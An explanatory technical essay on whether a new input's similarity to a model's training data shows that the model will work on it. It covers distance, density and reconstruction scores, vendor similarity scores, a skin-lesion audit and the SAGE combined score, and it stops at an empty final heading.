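# Similarity to training data as evidence that a model will work on new data

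## What a similarity score measures and what it is asked to show

A similarity score measures how close a new input or dataset is to a machine-learning model's training data. People compute one when nobody has yet checked the model's answers. They tend to accept an answer if the new case is close to the training data, but if it is far away, they may run a test, ask an expert or gather more data first. The score depends on the features used to describe each case and the distance measure used to compare them, so the same input can score high under one choice and low under another.

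People want similarity scores because correct answers, or labels, are scarce for new data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from business. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a later chargeback, and it learns that a borrower has defaulted months after making the loan. A subscription service can count a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity. In engineering design, a label is available at any time, but producing it can take hours of simulation. The inputs are available immediately and without extra work, and a similarity score is an attempt to learn something about errors from them alone.

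### What an ordinary test establishes

A model learns from training data, which for most of the models discussed here means inputs paired with labels. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training, run the model on this held-out test data and compare its answers with the labels. The comparison gives the task error: how often, or by how much, the model's answer differs from the correct one. For n test examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a model f and a loss ℓ that puts a number on each mistake, the measured error is

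(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) calls a model's average error on the test data the empirical error. Users want to know the expected error, the average over endless new cases from the same source. The paper gives three conditions that together allow the empirical error to be used in place of the expected error: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

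A model generalises when its task error stays low on data outside its training set. It can generalise to new samples from the source of its training data and still fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different source or process. Even a close copy of the original source can differ enough to raise the error. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Well-known models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking held. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled.

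Larger differences between the training data and the new data do more damage. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned to recognize the one simple texture that the engine used for every roadside.

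### Two ways for new data to differ

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the correct answer for each input, described by P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

A changed labelling rule is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the correct answer for the same or a similar input differs from what it was in training. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so the correct label for a picture of the same glass depends on the region. Many papers call this concept shift or concept drift.

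A similarity score that uses only inputs can detect the cartoons but not the regional differences in vocabulary. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme case in which the inputs keep exactly the same distribution but every label flips, so cats become dogs and dogs become cats. A classifier that was wrong 3% of the time would then be wrong 97% of the time, but its similarity scores would not change.

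### Four claims, from weak to strong

People use similarity scores to back quite different statements:

1. This input is unusual.
2. The model is more likely to be wrong on this input.
3. The error rate on this batch is about x.
4. The error rate is at most x, with a stated probability.

Each needs evidence that the one above it does not.

A developer can support **claim 1, that an input is unusual**, without any labels for the task. The developer must show that the score separates familiar inputs that were not in the training set from inputs from some other source. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three foreign inputs lie at distances 9,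 6 and 4 from the training data, and two familiar ones lie at 5 and 2. The foreign input is farther away in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Multiplying every distance by 100 would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on order.

"Unusual" here means unusual under the chosen features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A common distance score, computed on the classifier's internal features, reached an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two largely overlapped in its features.

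**Claim 2 is that the model is more likely to be wrong on inputs with low similarity.** Testing this claim, unlike the first, requires labels. The developer checks whether wrong answers get lower similarity scores than right ones on calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training and used to relate the score to measured error. These examples must include unfamiliar inputs, or the developer will know the relation only where the score is high. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson, 2025) offers evidence of this kind for its SAGE score, reporting that model performance rose after inputs were filtered by score.

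AUROC can also be used here, with wrong and right answers as the two kinds of case, so it is easy to mistake evidence for claim 1 for evidence for claim 2. A score can do well on one and badly on the other. A cartoon cat may be far from every training photograph and still get the right label. The dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues looked familiar, but the classifier could not label them correctly because "dog" was not among its answers. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the difference to the goals themselves. The best possible score for spotting OOD inputs is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which compares how common an input is in the foreign source with how common it is in the familiar one, and does not take the model's errors into account.

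An AUROC also depends on the mix of cases used to compute it. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, re-examined 11,019 answers that a language model had given on four sets of questions, and 35 scores meant to flag the wrong ones. Among the 595 possible pairs of scores, they found 66 in which one score beat the other on each of the four sets but lost on some mixture of them. This can happen because a pooled AUROC also compares wrong answers from one set with right answers from another. A score may rank the answers within each set perfectly and still place nearly everything from one set above everything from another. So a score that a developer picks for its benchmark AUROC may not be the better choice when the proportions of cases differ from the benchmark's.

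The third claim is that the model's error rate will be about x. Good ranking is not enough to support this claim, because the number itself has to be right. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, a paper on breast cancer risk, evaluates the two separately. It uses AUROC to measure whether malignant cases get higher predicted risks than benign ones, and a further check to see whether the predicted probabilities match the outcomes.

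The claim that a model will work on new data is about a batch of inputs, and scoring each input separately can miss how the batch differs from the training data. A single-input score compares one case with the training data, while a whole-dataset score compares two collections, including how often each kind of case appears in them. Ten thousand copies of one training example would each get the top single-input score, although the batch as a whole is very different from the training set.

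Developers can use many labelled batches to convert a whole-dataset score into an estimated error rate. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes a method in which they measure each batch's shift from the training data and pair it with the model's true accuracy on that batch. From these pairs, they learn to predict accuracy on a batch without labels. Another method, importance weighting, recomputes performance on old labelled data, giving more weight to cases that are common in the new batch. It assumes that the labelling rule has not changed.

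Leest and colleagues show how much that assumption matters, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. In one simulation, customers became less active. Importance weighting estimated F1 with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. In another, a database fault replaced the recorded activity of half the customers with zeros. The error was then 0.16 for importance weighting and 0.09 for assuming no change. Many of the customers with zeros were still active and unlikely to leave, so the correct prediction for a row of zeros had changed. Individual rows in the faulty batch may still look normal, because the old data also contained inactive customers.

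In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most estimates from the steadier of two methods fell within 10 percentage points of the radar detector's true error rate. That is precise enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 40%, but not from one of 10%.

**Claim 4 is that the error rate is at most x.** This guarantees, with a stated probability and under stated assumptions, that task error will not exceed x. It needs a proof as well as data, and the proof needs something that links the new data to the old. Without such a link, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but cannot identify which labelling rule produced the data. The link can be an assumption, such as that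 the shift is a pure covariate shift. Otherwise somebody has to label examples from the new source, which people hoped the score would make unnecessary.

### A worked example: the score in PhysicsAI

PhysicsAI is engineering software that learns from past simulations to predict how a new design will behave. It comes from Altair, which is now part of Siemens, as Digital Engineering 24/7 (2025) notes. With a prediction, the program can show a similarity score, which Altair's *Similarity Score*, a help page, defines as

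1 − d/d_ref

where d is the distance from the new design to the nearest training design, and d_ref is the largest distance between any two training designs. With d = 3 and d_ref = 10, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A design identical to a training design scores 1.0. A score of 0.0 means that the nearest training design is as far away as the two most distant training designs are from each other. At d = 14 the score is −0.4: the new design lies farther from its nearest neighbour than the whole training set is wide. Nothing stops the score from falling further.

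A score of 0.7 is 1 minus a ratio of two distances. The formula uses neither predictions nor simulation results, so the score does not mean a 70% chance that the prediction is right. The older name encouraged that misreading, since the 2024 edition of the help page, Altair's *Confidence Score*, called the same scale a confidence score. Siemens describes the measure as geometric, and if the distance depends on shape alone, an accurate model and an inaccurate one trained on the same designs will both show 0.7 for the same new design.

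The formula directly supports only claim 1, but the vendors also make claim 2. The help page says that a negative score probably means a low-quality prediction. Altair's 2025 release notes suggest using the score to "qualify results based on expected accuracy" and to reject predictions that score low. Siemens presents it as a way to decide when to rely on the model and when to run the full simulation. Claim 2 may well be true, but showing it would require scoring and fully simulating a set of new designs, and finding that errors rise as the score falls. The help page and the release notes give no such figures.

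Ansys, a competitor, is more careful on this point. In *Confidence Score*, the help page for a similar feature, it tells users that its score is not an accuracy percentage, a statistical probability or a direct measure of error magnitude. Ansys also sets its scale differently, so that 95% of the training data score above roughly 0.66 whether the model is good or poor. A 0.7 on that scale means that the model's uncertainty about the new design falls within the usual range for its training data, whereas a 0.7 in PhysicsAI means that the nearest training design is three tenths of d_ref away.

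The reference distance d_ref depends only on the two training designs that are farthest apart. Adding one unusual design that increases this distance from 10 to 30 raises the score of a new design at d = 3 from 0.7 to 0.9, although the new design is no closer to any training design. If the training set is very uniform and its two most distant designs are only 0.5 apart, the same d = 3 gives 1 − 6 = −5. Altair warns of abnormally low scores for such uniform training sets, especially when the designs differ by no more than the small irregularities that come from dividing a shape into a mesh for computation. The program may show no score if the training data hardly vary at all or contain fewer than two samples.

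## Choosing the features, the distance and the reference data

The PhysicsAI score starts from a distance d between two designs, and that distance depends on which features it compares. A steel bracket and a plastic bracket of the same shape are identical if d compares only geometry, but far apart if it also compares materials. Anyone who builds a similarity score has to choose which features describe a case, how to combine differences in those features into a distance, and which examples to measure from.

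### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that calling two things similar means little unless we say in what respect. He imagined three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, and one of water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The plain water and the acid look most alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person needs to know which glasses hold water. If the reference data contained only plain water, a similarity score based on colour would rate the acid as familiar and the dyed water as strange.

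Counting every property, so as not to favour any, does not help. Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, showed why in 1969 with what he called the ugly duckling theorem. Take two ducklings, A and B, and a young swan, C. Treat a property as the class of birds that have it. Three birds can form eight classes:

| Class | A in it? | B in it? | C in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no bird | no | no | no |
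| A only | yes | no | no |
| B only | no | yes | no |
| C only | no | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | no |
| A and C | yes | no | yes |
| B and C | no | yes | yes |
| all three | yes | yes | yes |

The two ducklings have the same entry in four rows: "no bird", "C only", "A and B" and "all three". Each duckling also has the same entry as the swan in four rows. If every class counts equally, the swan is as similar to each duckling as the ducklings are to each other. Goodman made the same point by counting only the classes that contain both members of a pair. Every pair has two such classes here, and 2ⁿ⁻² in a world of n things.

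The theorem also holds for features that a program derives from other features. 37steps, a blog on pattern recognition, describes objects by k yes/no features and forms every logical combination of them, 2^(2^k) in all. Any two objects that differ in at least one original feature agree on exactly half of the combinations. With two features, they agree on 8 of the 16 combinations.

In practice, a score would use only some of the 16, and deciding which to leave out is a judgement about what matters that has to come from knowledge of the task. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes avoiding that judgement by weighting each class by the length of a computer program that generates it, so that simple properties count for more. This breaks the tie between the birds, but the correct answer may not depend on the simple properties.

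Goodman also applied his argument to prediction, which brings it close to using similarity as evidence that a model will generalise. Suppose that all measurements so far lie on a straight line. They also lie on many wavy curves, so the next point could resemble them by falling on the line or on any of those curves. Goodman wrote that the future will certainly resemble the past, but that he was not sure in what way. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe placed his own theorem and Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds under one general result. An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so those observations alone give no more reason to expect green than blue in the first emerald examined afterwards.

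Similarity scores can still be useful. Goodman accepted that when several laboratory methods place colours or tones in closely matching positions, nearness on the resulting map is a fair standard of similarity for that quality. He warned against relying on overall similarity, because the weight of one quality against another changes with the purpose. A developer can fix the weights for one purpose, which gives the distance a definite meaning. Data can then help to settle whether that meaning is right for the task.

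### Features and their units

Even the choice of units affects how much weight each feature gets in the distance. Suppose a bank describes borrowers by age in years and income in dollars, and compares a 30-year-old who earns 40,000 with two others. One is 70 and earns 40,100, and the other is 31 and earns 41,000. The straight-line distance is about 108 to the 70-year-old and 1,000 to the 31-year-old. With income in thousands of dollars, the distances become about 40 and 1.4, so the 31-year-old is now closer. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but giving every feature the same weight is also a choice.

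For images and text, developers usually measure distance between representations rather than raw inputs. The representation of an input x is the list of numbers e(x) that a trained network computes for it, often in the layer just before its final answer. Distance on raw pixels can be misleading because moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values without changing what it shows. A representation can help because training has already made the differences that matter for the task prominent. However, training does not require the network to preserve other differences, including some that would show that an input is unlike the training data.

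### Four ways to measure

**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the average distance from an input to its k closest training examples:

d_k(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖e(x) − e(xᵢ)‖

where the sum runs over those k examples and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. With k = 1 and geometric features, this is the d in PhysicsAI. Some developers use the distance to the k-th neighbour alone. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the training data, and a user can look at the neighbours to see why an input scored as it did.

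The results depend on k, the number of nearest training examples used. At k = 1, a single stray training example makes everything around it look familiar. At k = 50, a rare kind of case with only five training examples looks strange, because at least 45 of the neighbours must be other kinds of case. Longer representations also need far more data. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest example takes about 2^d times as much data, which is about 65,000 times as much for a representation of only 16 numbers.

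**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input lies from a group's mean, relative to how much the group varies in each direction. Its square is

M(x) = (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ)

where μ is the group's mean and Σ its covariance matrix, a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together. With several classes, the score uses the smallest value over the classes. Suppose a group has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A point 10 units out in the first direction has M = 10²/10² = 1, while a point only 5 units out in the second has M = 5²/1² = 25.

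This distance does not depend on the features' units, and the developer needs to keep only the means and one matrix. But it treats each group as a single cloud, so if the training data form a ring, the empty centre gets a distance of zero. It also gives a lot of weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary. Where the standard deviation is 0.01, a deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to M, even if that direction is irrelevant to the task.

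**Reconstruction error** comes from a model that compresses an input and then rebuilds it:

r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

where E compresses and D rebuilds. Because both have learned from the training data only, the hope is that they will rebuild familiar inputs well and foreign ones badly. They need no labels, and a comparison of the input with its rebuilt version can show which part of it is unusual.

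Suppose the training points all lie near the line y = x, and the model keeps only an input's position along that line. It rebuilds (3, 3) exactly, but turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2. It also rebuilds (1000, 1000) exactly, even if that point is far from all the training data. A low reconstruction error means that the model's compression loses little of the input, which can be true of inputs unlike any in the training set.

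**Estimated density** measures how thickly the training data lie around an input. One simple estimate puts a small bump K of width h on every training example and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K_h(e(x) − e(xᵢ))

The usual score is log p̂(x), the log of the estimated density of the training data at input x, and a low score means the input is unusual. Density is higher near a thousand training examples than near just one, while the distance to the nearest example can be the same in both cases. Mahalanobis distance is closely related to density, since it corresponds to modelling each class as a single Gaussian distribution.

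### Why density can mislead

Density can be a misleading measure of whether an image resembles the training data. An image generator trained on a collection of photographs can assign a likelihood to any new picture, meaning the density that the model gives it. Foreign pictures should get low values, but according to Li and colleagues, several groups found in 2018 that some generators gave higher likelihood to images from a foreign dataset than to images from the dataset they were trained on.

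Nalisnick and colleagues and, in 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues explained this by studying normalizing flows, a family of generators that can compute likelihood exactly. Their design makes these models mainly learn low-level correlations between pixels rather than what the picture shows. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in photographs of almost anything, so a picture unlike the training data can fit these correlations as well as one that resembles it, or better.

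Newer generators have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to restore noisy images. The model had been trained on ImageNet, and they used its training loss as the score. The score did reasonably well at detecting photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often restored noisy texture images accurately although it had never trained on them, as also happened with the point (1000, 1000) above.

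Part of the problem would remain even with a perfect density model. In an example from Li and colleagues, inputs are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and foreign inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. The true density of familiar inputs is the same at −2 and 2, but an input at −2 is almost certainly familiar, while one at 2 may well be foreign. The AUROC of this perfect model works out at about 0.86. A model that wrongly centred the familiar data far below 0 would rate larger numbers as less familiar, and its AUROC would be higher, at about 0.92.

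Density in the training data is only the denominator of p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the best score for spotting foreign inputs. Without the numerator, the score also depends on how the developer describes the data. Suppose a factory drills holes with radii spread evenly between 0 and 10 mm. Holes with radii of 1 mm and 9 mm have the same density if the data record radius, but the smaller hole has nine times the density of the larger one if they record area. The ratio of two sources' densities would be the same under both descriptions.

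The level of detail in the features also matters. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed accounts for one picture in 2,000 and each cat breed for one in 20. A density model that tracks breeds would then rate a typical dog 100 times more unusual than a typical cat. This distinction is useless for detecting horses or cars, and coarser features that separate the pictures only into dogs and cats would work better.

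Some researchers have proposed measuring typicality instead, meaning whether an input falls where most samples fall. If samples follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1 in each of 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of them lie about 100 units from the centre. Samples almost never land near the centre, even though the density is highest there. An input at the centre is therefore very atypical if typicality is judged by distance from the centre, but perfectly typical if it is judged by the average of the 10,000 coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample. Measuring typicality therefore doesn't avoid Goodman's problem, because somebody still has to choose the respect in which an input should be typical.

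### What learned features leave out

A classifier learns features that help it tell its training classes apart. Li and colleagues tested how well those features also separate familiar inputs from foreign ones. They took four image classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and three foreign collections: the textures, the iNaturalist photographs, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains pictures of things outside those classes. For each pairing of model and collection, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from foreign inputs using the model's features, and tested it on examples it had not seen. A real detector has no such foreign examples to learn from. They argue that if even the oracle fails, the features lack the information needed to separate the two, and no distance computed on them can recover it.

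On the harder foreign collections, the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. The separation improved slowly as models got larger. Even with the largest model tested, which had trained on internet-scale data, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The true limit may be somewhat less severe, because a linear oracle can miss patterns that a more flexible classifier would find.

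The three-class model from the previous section is the extreme case. Mahalanobis distance barely flagged dogs on that model, and the model's 95% accuracy on its own classes did not reveal the problem.

Even when the features contain the relevant information, irrelevant variation may obscure it in the distance. Li and colleagues recomputed Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions of variation in the combined familiar and foreign data, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four models, irrelevant directions explained nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

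A developer cannot use the same method, because choosing the directions required the foreign data. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD also made textures and iNaturalist photographs harder to detect. Two refinements of Mahalanobis distance look for irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but they improved detection little or not at all on the transformers. In another experiment, on features from a residual network, the researchers moved the covariance matrix step by step towards one that treats every direction alike. With each step, the model fitted the familiar data less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. On those features, the scaling that is supposed to be the strength of Mahalanobis distance made detection worse.

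A developer can also show the network foreign examples during training, so that it learns features for them. This works when the examples resemble the foreign inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. A related method, outlier exposure, trains a model to be uncertain on a broad collection of foreign examples. It improved detection on most of their tests for new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar classes, where the model should have kept working. Training this way to get a better warning may therefore make the model generalise worse.

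### An audit on skin lesions

The way a model is trained can even reverse the ranking that a distance gives. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) examined networks trained to classify skin lesions using labelled images from ISIC 2018, a public collection. The images from outside that collection came from PAD-UFES-20, which contains smartphone photographs and patient data. Each network represented a lesion as 16 numbers.

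Training had included a second classifier that predicted which collection an image came from, and had favoured representations from which this classifier predicted poorly. Developers do this so that a diagnosis will depend on the lesion rather than the camera or clinic. Tran audited 13 trained networks in three families, which differed in the strength of an extra penalty meant to separate information about the lesion from information about its context.

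Eight scorers were then used on each network to separate PAD-UFES images from ISIC test images. Five used distance: Mahalanobis distance, the angle to the nearest class mean, and nearest-neighbour distance with k set to 1, 10 and 50. The other three used estimated density, the classifier's confidence, and a combination of confidence with a kind of reconstruction error. Average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and was 0.40 for Mahalanobis distance.

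The foreign images (PAD-UFES) lay closer to the training data than the home test images (ISIC) did. In the family without the extra penalty, the median squared Mahalanobis distance was 8.57 for PAD-UFES and 13.50 for ISIC, and PAD-UFES was closer in all 13 networks. Tran looked at two possible reasons. The foreign representations had a slightly shorter median length, and about 62 to 64% of them were nearest to the largest class, ordinary moles, compared with 53% of the home images. Neither difference fully accounted for the gap, which remains unexplained.

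The 16 numbers still contained information about the source. Three ordinary classifiers, trained on those numbers with the source as the label, predicted it with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. The best was a random forest, which can use non-linear patterns; the two linear classifiers reached at most about 0.75. Reversing the Mahalanobis score would have given an AUROC of about 0.60, but a developer without foreign images would have had no reason to reverse it.

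The result applies narrowly, and Tran states most of its limits. The training had aimed to make PAD-UFES in particular indistinguishable, so the audit does not show that distances fail on other foreign images. Tran also tested one conventional network for comparison, and the distance scorers averaged 0.828 on it. That network also had a different design and 2,048 numbers instead of 16, so the comparison cannot show that the attempt to hide the source caused the failure.

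The audit also tested claim 1 but not claim 2, because Tran did not relate the scores to diagnostic error. If a network diagnoses both collections equally well, similar scores for both may be appropriate.

### Which examples to measure from

The natural reference set is the data the model learned from, but many models learn in stages. A developer may take a network already trained on a vast general collection and fine-tune it on a smaller one. Some of the best detectors in the tests by Li and colleagues had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the pictures in ImageNet-OOD come. They were much better at flagging those pictures than other models of similar accuracy, because the pictures were not really new to them. A distance measured only from the fine-tuning data can also make an input seem unfamiliar when the model trained on many like it earlier. If a supplier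 does not disclose the training data, an outside user has to use a substitute.

Interpreting a score also requires knowing what distance is normal, and the training examples cannot show this. Each is at distance zero from itself, and the network has adjusted its features to fit them. New cases from the same source will usually lie farther out, even when they are ordinary. Their distances should instead be compared with those of examples from the familiar source that were held out of training, as in Tran's audit. The held-out examples must be independent of the training data. If several photographs of one patient fall on both sides of the split, normal distances will look too short and ordinary new patients will look unusual.

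The developer must also decide whether to measure distance from the whole reference set or from each class separately. An input halfway between two tight classes may be near the overall mean but far from every example. Measuring from each class avoids this problem, but gives poor estimates for classes with few examples. Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes, as Li and colleagues and Tran did, makes the estimate more stable but assumes that every class varies in the same way.

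### Checks before trusting a distance

The first check on a distance uses pairs of inputs whose similarity is clear from the task. The distance should stay small when the inputs differ only in something that should not matter, such as the units or the brightness of a photograph, and grow when they differ in something that changes the correct answer, such as acid in place of water. If it does not grow, the features are wrong for the purpose, and adjusting the distance formula will not help.

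The next step is to score familiar examples from outside the training set alongside samples from several foreign sources, since a distance that works on one source may fail on another. The direction of the difference between the scores matters as well as its size. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the distance places the foreign samples closer to the training data than the familiar ones, so a developer who sets a threshold without checking would tend to accept foreign inputs and reject familiar ones.

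When a distance fails to separate a foreign sample from familiar data, a simple classifier can be trained to separate them using the same features, then tested on examples it has not seen. If it succeeds, the features contain the necessary information and the problem is the distance. If even a flexible classifier fails, the features probably lack that information, and a different representation is needed. The classifier cannot replace a general score, because it has learned to recognize only the foreign source it was trained on.

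The choice of features should also take into account how they were produced. If a developer trained a network to ignore the difference between two hospitals, its features may also fail to detect data from a third, so the developer should test them before relying on them for that purpose.

The last step is to vary the choices made without a strong reason, such as the number of neighbours, the scaling, the reference sample, and whether to use one covariance matrix or several. If the ranking of the inputs changes a lot, the predictions you trust depend on those arbitrary choices. A stable ranking can still be misleading. In the skin-lesion audit, nearest-neighbour distance gave almost the same wrong result at k = 1, 10 and 50.

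## Building a combined score: the SAGE method step by step

Every measure of similarity misses some kinds of unusual input, so a developer may want to combine several. Schreyer and colleagues do this with SAGE (supervised autoencoder for generalizability estimation). It combines nearest-neighbour distance, reconstruction error and a classifier's confidence into a score between 0 and 1, where a low score means the input is unusual.

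Their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of vehicles and animals, show why they wanted more than one measure. Blurred photographs had a lower reconstruction error than the training images, probably because they had less detail to rebuild, but they lay farther from their nearest neighbours and the classifier was less confident about them. The classifier was perfectly confident about some images of random coloured noise, but their distance and reconstruction error were both high.

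### A companion network

SAGE computes its score with a second network, which the developer trains on the same data as the model being checked. It does not use that model's internals. The second network's encoder compresses each input into a few numbers. From those numbers, a decoder is trained to rebuild the input, and a task head is trained to do the task, such as naming the digit in a picture.

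Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors of both the decoder and the task head. Without the decoder, the encoder could discard everything except what separates the classes, the weakness that Li and colleagues found in classifiers' features. Without the task head, it might use its few numbers to record stroke slant and thickness, and place a 4 next to a 9.

Schreyer and colleagues built a companion for each of three datasets, and used a separate model for each to see whether the scores said anything about another model's errors:

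| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | handwritten digits | colour photographs | body measurements of shellfish |
| Task | name the digit | name the vehicle or animal | predict the number of shell rings |
| Values per input | 784 | 3,072 | 8 |
| Values after compression | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| Neighbours used, k | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Separate model | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | random forest |

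Two numbers were enough for the digits, since the companion's own classifier reached an F1 of 0.979 on test images. The researchers chose 16 for CIFAR-10 because the training loss stopped improving beyond that. They trained all three companions on a laptop.

### From three measures to one score

For a new input, the companion gives the nearest-neighbour distance, computed on the compressed values, and the reconstruction error. It also gives the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer. The researchers first calibrated this confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by a number T. They chose T using 2,000 images kept out of training so that the confidence would match how often the answers were right. If the raw outputs for two classes are 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2.

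These measures are in different units, so averaging them directly would make little sense. SAGE replaces each one with the share of training examples that have a more extreme value:

Eᵢ(x) = P(Xᵢ > xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the new input's value on measure i and Xᵢ is the value for a random training example. The score is the geometric mean of the three shares:

SAGE(x) = (E₁ × E₂ × E₃)^(1/3)

Higher values must mean "more unusual" on every measure, so the researchers use the negative log of confidence. Using confidence itself would give higher scores to inputs that the classifier was unsure about. For the abalone data, which have no classes, the researchers list the predicted value in place of confidence but don't explain how it becomes a measure of uncertainty.

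Converting to shares also undoes most of the calibration, because it keeps only the order of the confidences. With two classes, dividing the outputs by T would not change that order.

Suppose half the training examples lie farther from their neighbours than a new input does, 40% have a larger reconstruction error, and 30% have a lower confidence. The input's score is (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.39. If the three shares were instead 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the score would be 0.0081^(1/3) = 0.201. That input would pass the strictest threshold in the main analysis, 0.2, because it is very ordinary on the first two measures, even though only 1% of the training examples are more extreme on the third.

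Lower thresholds are far more lenient. At a threshold of 0.05, an input with two shares of 0.9 passes as long as at least 10 of the 60,000 training digits are more extreme on the third measure. If only one is, the score is about 0.024, and if none is, the score is 0. An input just outside the training range on one measure therefore gets the same score as one that is far outside it on all three.

The score also isn't a percentile. A threshold of 0.1 kept 93.7% of the training digits, so only 6.3% of them fell below it, not 10%. You can't learn much about the companion's quality from the average score on the training data either. Whether the companion was good or bad, that average would be (3/4)³, or about 0.42, if the three measures were unrelated, and 0.5 if they always ranked the inputs alike.

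SAGE also gives its three measures equal weight, though the best weights can depend on the kind of image. *SABRE* (2026) describes a system that chooses and weights OOD detectors using a small labelled sample. On natural photographs, detectors based on confidence got much of the weight. On images of tissue, the system switched them off and reversed the scores of the density detectors. This step raised detection on tissue from near chance to nearly as good as the best single detector. SAGE has no such step, so a measure that points the wrong way still gets a third of the weight.

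In medical imaging, a change of scanner or imaging protocol can raise reconstruction error even for healthy tissue, according to the review *Variational Autoencoders for Medical Image Segmentation*.

SAGE can also expose the training data. Anyone who computes the score needs the compressed values of every training example to measure distance and the decoder to measure reconstruction error. They can feed those values into the decoder to get an approximate copy of each training example. How much the copies reveal depends on how well the decoder works, but the risk is obvious if the examples are medical images or company designs. Schreyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave privacy-preserving versions to future work.

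### Results on digits, photographs and abalone

The researchers created unfamiliar inputs by distorting each test digit in eight ways. They mirrored it in two directions, inverted its brightness, blurred it, and applied mild and strong versions of both noise and stretching. On MNIST, the mean SAGE score was 0.444 for training digits, 0.441 for untouched test digits and 0.075 for distorted ones. The small gap between training and untouched test digits is reassuring, because shares taken from the training examples could have made new digits look unusual.

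They then discarded inputs that scored below a threshold and gave the rest to the separate model. ResNet18 had an F1 of 0.99 on untouched test digits and 0.76 on distorted ones. Discarding distorted digits that scored below 0.05 raised the F1 on the rest to 0.90.

Average precision summarises how often the labels that the model rates as most probable are correct. On distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose from 0.44 to 0.86 at a threshold of 0.2. Photographs mirrored left to right scored about as high as untouched ones, as a user would want, because mirroring doesn't change the correct label.

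For the abalone, they added noise, removed or inverted measurements, and doubled or halved them while keeping the number of rings the same. The random forest's typical error fell as the threshold rose. The doubling and halving were meant to imitate larger and smaller species, but they also change how measurements relate to ring count. A small abalone with doubled measurements may look like an ordinary larger one, but its correct ring count is still that of the small one.

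### What the improvement means

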